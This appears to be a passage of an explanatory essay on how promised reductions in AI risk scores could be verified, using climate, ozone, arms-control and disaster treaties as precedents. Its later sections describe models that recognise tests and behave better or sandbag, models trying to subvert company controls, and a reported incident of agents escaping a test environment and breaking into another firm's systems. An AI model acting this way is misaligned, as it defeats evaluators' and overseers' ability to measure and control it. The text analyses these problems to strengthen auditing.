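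With those official weights and all six gases, the Community's total fell by 3.5 percent over the decade. Breaking the total down, as in the invented AI example where the weapons score rose, shows that lower methane emissions accounted for 57 percent of the fall. Carbon dioxide emissions, which made up four fifths of the total, fell by half a percent. The total hid that emissions of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), mostly refrigerants, nearly doubled, from 24 to 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

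Scientists keep revising the global warming potentials (GWPs) used to weight each gas, so the negotiators decided that a revised GWP would apply only to commitment periods adopted after the revision. Index builders could copy this rule, because mixing old and new weights can distort the measured change in a total. In New Zealand, where many cattle and sheep emit methane, emissions of the three main gases grew by 17.9 percent from 1990 to 2001 under the 1995 weights and by 17.4 percent under the 2001 weights. Using the old weights for 1990 and the new ones for 2001 would have put the growth at 21 percent.

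### Whether equal totals mean equal warming

Suppose one country emits 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide every year and another emits 1 million tonnes of methane. If each tonne of methane counts as 23 tonnes of carbon dioxide, their totals are identical. Carbon dioxide largely stays in the air, so after fifty years the first country has released 1,150 million tonnes and the warming it causes is still rising. The second country's methane breaks down about as fast as the country emits more, so after a few decades the warming it causes nearly levels off.

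The physicist Myles Allen and colleagues made this criticism and proposed a different way to use the same weights, called GWP*. In the version they published in 2018, what counts is the change in the rate of methane emissions, because a lasting rise in the rate warms the planet roughly as a one-off release of carbon dioxide does:

carbon dioxide equivalent per year = (change in yearly methane emissions over 20 years / 20) × 100 × GWP₁₀₀

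This gives zero for a country whose methane emissions stay at 1 million tonnes a year, though later versions add a small amount for constant emissions. It gives minus 115 million tonnes a year for a country that has cut its emissions from 2 million to 1 million tonnes over twenty years, and plus 115 million for one that has gone from zero to 1 million tonnes.

Both of those countries now emit the same amount of methane, but GWP* gives one a large credit and the other a large debit. Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner argued in 2019 that applying GWP* to single countries is unfair because it rewards those that polluted most in the past. GWP* tracks temperature better, but the physics doesn't determine whether it is also the right way to share out obligations.

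The argument for putting several gases in a single basket is that it saves money. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that the climate convention calls for cost-effective policies that secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". If sealing a gas well costs less per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent than closing a coal plant, a country that counts both towards one total can seal the well first. In a 1999 modelling study in *Nature*, John Reilly and colleagues found that cutting several gases could make the Kyoto targets much cheaper to meet than cutting carbon dioxide alone. But under stricter targets, the two strategies led to noticeably different amounts of climate change, even though they counted as equivalent.

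Cheap reductions can also attract more money than they cost. Kyoto let industrialised countries count certified reductions from projects in developing countries towards their own targets. HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, had a weight of 11,700, so a factory that destroyed one tonne of it earned credits for 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The lawyer Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that these credits would bring in about €4.7 billion, for work that cost around €100 million. The weight was reasonable as physics, but attaching a price to it led to this overpayment and gave factories a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

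The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the weights. Russia and Ukraine had allowances equal to their 1990 emissions, but their economies had collapsed by the time of the Kyoto conference. According to UNFCCC figures for the three main gases, Russia's emissions were 39 percent below the 1990 level in 1999, and Ukraine's were about 50 percent below it in 1998. Both could sell the surplus allowances to other countries. The United States never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew, but Igor Shishlov and colleagues concluded in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period had complied, nine of them by using credits or allowances from elsewhere. They also found that most of the overachievement came from the Russian and Ukrainian surplus. An AI company that measured its reduction from a date when its scores were unusually bad would start with a similar surplus.

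Governments have since set a goal for methane alone. In the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the EU launched in 2021 and more than 150 countries have joined, participants aim to cut the world's methane emissions by at least 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030. Cuts in carbon dioxide don't count towards this goal. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't divide the cut among countries, so if the world misses the goal, no particular country will have broken a commitment.

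### Ozone: adding only within groups

The 1987 Montreal Protocol also used a physical unit, but more cautiously. Each controlled substance has an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon once common in foams and refrigeration. The Centre for International Law's *The Montreal Protocol* (1987) lists values of 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, do much more damage per kilogram, with values from 3.0 for halon-1211 to 10.0 for halon-1301.

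The calculation is in UNEP's *Article 3*, from the UN Environment Programme's copy of the treaty:

1. Multiply the year's production of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential.
2. Add up the results within each group of substances.
3. Do the same for imports and for exports.
4. Add imports to production and subtract exports. The result is the country's consumption of that group.

The treaty has no fifth step that adds the groups together. Here is an invented country whose year-one figures are also its baseline:

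| Substance | Potential | Year one, tonnes | Year one, weighted | Year two, tonnes | Year two, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| **CFC group** | | | **1,400** | | **1,000** |
| Halon-1301 | 10.0 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |
| **Halon group** | | | **200** | | **300** |

A Kyoto-style total would have fallen from 1,600 to 1,300, a cut of 19 percent. Under the original Montreal terms, which froze halons at their 1986 level and halved CFCs in steps, the country would breach the halon limit however much it cut CFCs. It could still offset one CFC against another, for example by using 10 tonnes more CFC-113 and 8 tonnes less CFC-11. The same restriction applies between countries. The *Montreal Protocol*, as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, lets one country transfer part of its production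 allowance to another only if their combined production of any group stays within the limits for that group.

Grouping the chemicals can make protecting the ozone layer more expensive, because a country may have to pay for a costly cut in one group when a cheaper cut in another would work just as well. But it also kept industries from avoiding cuts by pointing to cuts made elsewhere. Trade-offs largely stopped mattering once governments moved from cutting these chemicals to banning them.

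Every country in the UN has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and production and use of the controlled substances have fallen by about 99 percent. Wikipedia's article *Montreal Protocol* quotes projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 in much of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

There has also been cheating that countries' own reports would not have revealed. By 2010, countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed from air measurements that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. The authorities there then acted against illegal producers, and global emissions had fallen back by 2019.

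The groups also couldn't prevent a shift to a danger that the unit didn't measure. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do practically no harm to ozone but trap a lot of heat. Kilogram for kilogram, the swap still helped the climate, since HFC-134a has a warming potential of 1,300, compared with 10,900 for CFC-12. But HFC use was growing quickly, as the European figures showed. In 2016, governments added HFCs to the treaty as a separate group, which countries count in carbon dioxide equivalent.

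### Warheads: counting what inspectors can check

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. Each side could have 6,000 warheads, and the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* adds ceilings inside that total:

| Warheads on | Limit after three years | After five years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployed missiles and bombers | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
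| Ballistic missiles (land and submarine) | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Heavy land-based missiles | – | – | 1,540 |
| Mobile land-based missiles | – | – | 1,100 |

The ceilings limited how a country could shift warheads between types of weapon. Ballistic missiles reach their targets in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, whereas bombers take hours and can turn back. A country that wanted its full 6,000 warheads had to put at least 1,100 on bombers, and was free to put more there. The heavy-missile ceiling applied in practice to the Soviet side, which had 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each and had to halve them. Mobile missiles had a ceiling because they are hard for the other side to find and count.

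An official fact sheet kept by the Federation of American Scientists (*START*, 1991) refers to 6,000 "accountable" warheads because nobody counted the actual ones. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, so satellite photographs of silos and submarines were enough to work out the total. For a new type of missile, the basic number was the most warheads its owner had ever tested it with. For bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the first 150 American ones counted as ten warheads each and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. All other nuclear bombers counted as one. A large bomber can carry up to 20 weapons, so 150 American bombers that counted as 1,500 warheads might have carried 3,000.

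This was a poor estimate of what the bombers could deliver, but both sides could check it without entering a weapons store. Because the rule undercounted the weapons on bombers but not those on missiles, it also gave both countries some incentive to favour bombers, which are slower. The reductions were complete by 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted missile warheads more accurately than before but bomber warheads less accurately. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Each side now declared the real number of warheads on each missile, but under the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*, every bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The treaty set no sub-limits, and each side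 had "the right to determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two sides chose this arbitrary number because neither normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. According to American officials cited by the analyst Hans Kristensen (2010), Washington wanted to count the weapons stored in nearby bunkers, but Russia refused in order to keep inspectors out.

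Kristensen applied the rule to the forces of the time:

| Country | Deployed strategic warheads | Warheads under the New START rule | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

The 1,310 uncounted warheads were more than all the other nuclear states had combined. Kristensen also noted that, without sub-limits, a country could use the places it saved on bombers to put more warheads on fast missiles, which is roughly what the START I ceilings were meant to prevent. Officials described the new limit as 74 percent below the START limit and 30 percent below the 2002 Moscow Treaty limit. Neither percentage compares like with like, because START attributed warheads by missile type, and under the Moscow Treaty the United States had counted weapons stored at bomber bases. Kristensen thought the treaty reduced the legal limit without really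 reducing the number of weapons, but he supported ratifying it because its main value was in the inspections.

Those inspections were quite intrusive. Each side could make 18 a year at short notice. In ten of them, inspectors could pick one missile at a base and count its warheads, which the host could cover as long as they could still be counted. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed equipment.

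The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Both countries said they still kept to its limits, but Russia had stopped exchanging data, and each had to rely mostly on its own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In September 2025 Russia proposed observing the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States didn't respond. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no binding limits on their arsenals, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that week. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks with no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they announced no arms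 control talks.

### Disasters: seven targets and no total

In 2015, UN member states meeting in Sendai, Japan, adopted a framework for reducing the damage from disasters by 2030. It has seven global targets. Four are about losses: deaths, people affected, economic loss relative to the world's GDP, and damage to infrastructure and basic services. The other three are more countries with disaster plans, more help for developing countries, and wider access to early warnings. The framework has no formula for combining them.

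Combining the targets into a total would have required an exchange rate between lives and money, and the ratio of deaths to damage varies enormously between disasters. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed more than 200,000 people and did about $10 billion of damage, while Hurricane Katrina in 2005 killed fewer than 2,000 and did more than $100 billion. Keeping the targets separate has been informative. UN reports from the 2020s put the death rate from disasters at about half its 2005–2014 level, while the proportion of people affected had risen by more than half, though some of that rise may come from better reporting. An average of the two could have shown progress or decline, depending on the weights.

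The Sendai targets are vague. Governments promised to reduce the losses "substantially", without giving a percentage, and the targets are for the whole world, so it is hard to say that any one country has failed.

### How the cases compare, and where AI differs

| Agreement | What justified adding | Limits on offsetting | How others checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Heat trapped over 100 years | None between gases | National inventories that expert teams reviewed |
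| Montreal | Damage to ozone | No offsetting between groups | National reports, plus independent air measurements |
| START I | Agreed number per missile or bomber | Ceilings on the most feared missiles | Satellites, data exchange and inspections |
| New START | Real count for missiles, one per bomber | None between missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange and 18 inspections a year |
| Sendai | Nothing, so no total | Not needed | National reports |

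A physical unit made it defensible to add different substances together, but it didn't settle whether a rise in one could offset a cut in another. The Montreal negotiators could have put all the substances under one total and chose not to. The arms negotiators had no such unit, since warheads vary widely in explosive power, so they used a counting convention that both sides accepted. This is some encouragement for people who want an AI index before there is a science of AI risk. But countries can shift towards whatever a convention undercounts. START I's ceilings within its total protected against this better than New START's total, which each side could divide as it chose. Those ceilings are the nearest precedent for a target that limits each AI hazard as well as the total.

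Checking worked best where someone could directly measure what the treaty limited. Air samples revealed illegal CFC-11 that the official reports had not shown. Kyoto's reviewers, whom the secretariat chose from experts nominated by governments and international organisations, mostly had to rely on each country's own estimates. Arms control negotiators chose an exact count of bombers over a more accurate estimate of bombs that they could not verify.

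The comparison fails for AI on two points. First, AI risks have no agreed physical unit. Reactor analysts can add up core damage, and methane and carbon dioxide can be compared by the heat they trap, but help with a virus and a tendency to resist shutdown have no common effect that anyone can measure. Second, counting by convention, as with warheads, requires objects to count. An AI developer can copy a model's weights in hours, and copies with different filters are not equally dangerous.

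The second difference is speed. Kyoto's negotiators fixed their weights in 1997 for a period that ended in 2012, and a tonne of methane was the same thing throughout. START I gave its parties seven years to reach the final limits, and the missiles it covered stayed in service for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and tests also become less useful over time, as HarmBench has. If a company and its evaluators froze the tests in 2026 for a promise due in 2031, the final score would probably be a poor measure of the 2031 models. If they updated the tests, the company would have to preserve its 2026 models, with their filters and settings, for five years so that the evaluators could rescore the baseline.

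## Verifying that a promised reduction happened

Suppose the company in the invented example promised to cut its average danger score by 10 percent, from 40 to 36, and reports a year later that the score is 35. An outside checker who wants to confirm this has six things to do:

1. Fix the baseline. The checker records which models the year-one scores describe, with which filters and settings, and keeps the models' answers so that someone can mark them again.
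2. Fix the tests and weights. The company and the checker agree on the version of each test, on who or what marks the answers, and on the weights.
3. Get access to the models that the promise covers, including any that only the company's staff use.
4. Measure again on the promised date, in the same way.
5. Compare the change with the measurement error.
6. Settle disputes, for example when the company thinks the judge misread its model's answers.

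The baseline needs the most careful measurement because every later comparison depends on it. If chance makes the year-one total 2 points too high, the company will appear to have made half of its promised 4-point cut before it does anything. A checker who can run extra test requests should use them to measure the baseline.

### Whether the fall is larger than the error

Suppose each category's score has a standard error of 4 points in each year, which is roughly what 100 to 150 requests give, and that the errors are independent. The total averages four categories, which halves its standard error to 2 points. The change between two years includes the errors from both, so its standard error is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points for the total and √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points for a single category.

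| | Year one | Year two | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20 | 50 | +30 | 5.3 |
| Cyber attack | 60 | 20 | −40 | 7.1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 40 | 30 | −10 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **35** | **−5** | **1.8** |

A change is statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The fall in the total is too small to confirm, but the rise in weapons is far larger than chance would produce.

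A lenient checker could test only whether the total fell at all, which a drop of 1.64 standard errors is enough to show. But the company promised a 10 percent cut, and its score is one point below that target, a margin of about 0.4 standard errors once the baseline's error is included. If the scores stayed the same, confirming the promised cut would take about twenty times as many requests, or 2,000 to 3,000 per category.

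If a checker simply compared the two totals, a company whose models hadn't changed would have about a 7 percent chance of appearing to have cut its total by a tenth, and one that had cut it by exactly a tenth would have only an even chance of passing. The two sides should agree in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt.

These figures assume that the errors in different categories are unrelated. Often they aren't, because the same automated judge marks all the answers, and if it is too lenient one year, all four scores are too low. If errors in different categories have a correlation of r, the standard error of one year's total is

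(4/√4) × √(1 + 3r)

The standard error of the total is 2 points when r is 0, about 3.2 when r is 0.5, and 4 when r is 1. The fall in the total is therefore 1.8, 1.1 and 0.9 standard errors, respectively. The rise in weapons is 5.3 standard errors in all three cases, because the weapons score is not an average.

An error that is the same in both years does less damage. If a judge scores every category 5 points too low each time, the change comes out right. But most judges' errors aren't a fixed number of points. With the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for the judge YuFeng-XGuard, a fall in the true share of unsafe answers from 40 to 35 percent would look like a fall from 32.8 to 30.3, or 7.8 percent. The company would have cut its unsafe answers by an eighth but would seem to have missed a 10 percent target. The checker can correct for this by having people mark a sample and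 estimating the judge's error rates from it, but the correction roughly doubles the random error.

Changing the judge between the two years is worse, because that change alone can produce the entire reported fall, and sending more requests would not reveal it. To detect it, the checker would have to run the new judge on the year-one answers, which is possible only if someone kept them.

### What one untested category does to the total

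Suppose the company won't let the checker test for weapons, perhaps because the test material is itself dangerous. The other three categories score 20, 40 and 30 in year two, for a sum of 90. The weapons score could be anything from 0 to 100, so the overall score lies between 90/4 = 22.5 and 190/4 = 47.5. It could have fallen by as much as 44 percent or risen by as much as 19 percent since year one.

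If the company had promised only to lower its total, the promise would count as kept for any weapons score below 70. The stricter promise of 36 would count as kept for any weapons score up to 54, almost three times the baseline.

The width of the range is 100 points multiplied by the weight of the missing category, so extra testing of cyber attack or manipulation can't narrow it. Giving weapons more weight helps stop a company from offsetting a rise there, but it also widens the range when the weapons score is missing. With half the weight on weapons, the total would lie anywhere from 15 to 65. Partial access narrows the range. If the checker can run half of the weapons test and the model scores 50 on it, the weapons score lies between 25 and 75, and the equally weighted total lies between 28.75 and 41.25.

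The two sides therefore need a rule for missing results, and the choice of rule affects whether the company gains by refusing access.

| Rule for the untested weapons category | Year-two total | Target of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the other three categories | 30 | Met |
| Reuse the year-one score of 20 | 27.5 | Met |
| Count it as 100 | 47.5 | Missed |

If the checker had been able to test the weapons category, the total would have been 35. A company that knows its weapons score has risen therefore looks better if it keeps the checker out, unless a missing category counts as 100. Counting it as 100 is harsh when secrecy laws keep the checker out, but an inspector with a security clearance could run the test and report only the score.

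### How much outside checkers can see

The access a checker needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. The auditor had to see the model's internal activations to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to one internal layer helped a lot in detecting lies by four large language models, and deeper layers added little.

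Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers they trained themselves for the tasks on group differences and swapped responses, so the exact trade-offs probably don't carry over to leading models. The pattern still matters for a reduction commitment, because sending more requests lets a checker measure a refusal rate more precisely but may not reveal that the company has doctored the answers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the top level they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, so anyone verifying a reduction today would still have to trust the company on some points.

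Outsiders could get little access to investigate a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

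NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant information itself because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

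OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Depending on the evaluation, the four firms can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls.

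Some safety researchers were disappointed, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because they were voluntary and involved credible partners. He thought they plausibly satisfied the White House pledge but not Altman's.

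The scope of this work matters as much as its depth. As ITPro describes them, the four assessments at OpenAI mainly concern whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. If these were the only outside checks on the company in the example, the checker would know the loss-of-control score of 40 but not the scores in the other three categories, so the year-two total could be anything from 10 to 85.

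### When the tests or the weights change

Evaluators replace tests that are no longer useful. Suppose that the year-one models have a total risk score of 40 on the original tests. A year later, a harder set comes out, on which the year-one models score 46 and their successors score 41. Comparing the published totals would show a rise from 40 to 41. On the harder set alone, the total fell from 46 to 41, or almost 11 percent, so the company kept its promise.

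Statisticians who compile price indexes have a similar problem when the goods people buy change. They measure each change on a common basket and multiply the changes together, which is called chaining. The chained total here is 40 × 41/46 ≈ 35.7. A company that did this every year would need to keep only the previous year's models, whereas a direct comparison over five years requires the original ones. But the errors accumulate. With the errors above, one comparison has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a chain of five has about 6.3.

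Changing the weights can be just as misleading, as the New Zealand emissions figures showed. If the company in the example used equal weights for year one and put half the weight on weapons for year two, it would report 40 for both years, although the total fell under equal weights and rose under the new ones. The checker should apply the same weights to both years, and anyone who revises the weights should also publish the result under the old weights.

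Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the assumptions behind it and to expire when one of them no longer holds. A promise that names a single date makes this worse, because a company could tighten its filters for the test and loosen them afterwards. Testing at several unannounced times in the year would make that harder.

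### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them and behave better than usual. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries concluded that this behaviour is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A model may hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, or hide a tendency to misbehave.

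Reduction targets are especially vulnerable to models that recognise tests, because getting better at recognising tests looks like getting safer. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 40 percent of cases, both in tests and in ordinary use, and its developer promises to cut that rate by 10 percent. If the next model recognises one test request in ten and refuses those, its score drops to 36 percent, which meets the target, although it treats its users no differently.

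This also weakens a common way of reading test results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. But failing the test is evidence of safety only if the model was trying to pass.

A checker can look for signs of test awareness by comparing test behaviour with records of real use, or by examining the model's internal activations. Both require much more access than sending requests from outside. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough: test awareness, the possibility that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally before release, and the fact that much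 depends on the company's own controls. A total that covers only released models could fall while the company's staff work with a more dangerous unreleased one.

The tools used to check a reduction can have the same weakness as the models they check. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. A judge and a tested model from the same developer may also share blind spots, and the resulting errors don't average out.

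### Who publishes the results and who settles disputes

A company that chooses which results to publish can lower its reported total without improving its models. Suppose the true total is still 40 and each run of the tests has a standard error of 2 points. If the company runs the whole set four times and publishes only the lowest result, it will report about 38 on average, a drop equal to half of the promised cut.

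Outside evaluators don't always solve this problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

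Redacting one category score has the same effect as refusing to let anyone test that category, so the checker should at least be allowed to say which results are missing. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

Companies also need a way to object. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving them a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and having a separate body oversee the auditors. The obvious remedy for a disputed score is to measure again, but the rules have to limit the number of retests. Suppose a company's true year-two total is 38 and its target is 36. If each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the company has a 16 percent chance of passing on one measurement. If it can demand three retests and keep the best of the four results, its chance rises to 50 percent. Averaging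 all four results instead would lower it to about 2 percent.

### The case for checking one figure

A good statistical argument for a single total is that a checker can use it to confirm an improvement too small to confirm in any one category. Suppose the score in each of the four categories falls by 6 points. With the independent errors above, each change is only about 1.1 standard errors, so a checker couldn't confirm any of them separately. The total also falls by 6 points, but that is 2.1 standard errors, enough to confirm an improvement.

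Separate checks also produce more false alarms. If a checker tests four unchanged categories and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 19 percent. With a single total, the company and the checker have only one number to dispute, and the company can publish it without revealing where its models are weakest.

The gain in precision depends on independent errors, and it mostly disappears if one judge's mistakes affect every category. Checking the total also saves less work than it seems to, because the checker has to test all four categories to calculate it.

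A checker can use the total to confirm an overall improvement and the category figures to look for rises. A tolerance band of about 13 points would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 percent. Rises smaller than the band could be missed, but the 30-point rise in weapons would not be.

### The record of AI companies' promises

Nobody has yet verified a reduction in a total like this one, but there is evidence about how checkable AI companies' existing promises are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we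 may consider".

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The risk analysis group matters most for verifying a reduction, because it covers whether a company states how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it had exceeded that level.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
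| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **17%** |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51 percent overall, but only 28 percent on risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by imitating each other, but hardly any have stated an amount of risk that an outsider could check. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

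The scores rate documents, not conduct, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't mean that it keeps a third of its promises. A company with careful staff and a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which helped G42, the third-ranked company, write its framework.

The ranking is also fragile. The paper's table gives OpenAI 35 percent on governance, but its discussion gives 39 percent, which is probably left over from an earlier round of scoring. At 39 percent, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for first place.

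Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as a substantial acceleration of AI progress from 2020–2024 rates, such as a doubling. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, whereas an outsider could at least have tried to check the old one. xAI had committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards, but its new version says only that it may give them unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised to share its test results.

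The four weakened pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 fit the same tendency. One of its reviewers described a common pattern in which developers can apply their rules less strictly if competitors don't apply similar ones. Such a promise is much harder to verify because the checker also has to know what the competitors are doing. The institute also admits it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

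Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, but anyone can compare the old and new wording of a pledge. Companies can also have good reasons to change a pledge. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, and that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

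In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers a reason to write frameworks too vague for anyone to prove a violation. A numerical target would remove much of that vagueness, but a company would have to adopt one voluntarily.

### Checking computing power instead of risk

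Some proposals limit what goes into making a model instead of measuring its risk. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Inspectors can find and count the chips that do this work because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers.

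*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out how such verification could work. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report those between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency. They would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s at a declared site, open to inspection. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a hidden cluster of that size could pass the reporting level in about a week but would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the banned level. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

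Computing power is easier to verify than risk, but a poor substitute for it. One model may help people make weapons while another trained with the same computation does not, so checking computation can't reveal a shift from one hazard to another. The same computation also yields more capable models as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, a developer still using 10²⁴ FLOP after five years could train a model that would originally have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

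Someone therefore has to keep revising the limits. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and some researchers would revise such thresholds every couple of months. Under the draft treaty, the head of the agency could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a 15-member council approved it. The people who run a risk index could use a similar rule when a test suddenly stops working.

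Scholefield and colleagues recommend using computing power to decide which models need close oversight, then auditing those models and the developer's security and governance. Records of computing power could also help verify a reduction commitment. If a company had to declare its chips and large training runs, an auditor could see which models it had trained and notice if it had left one out of the total.
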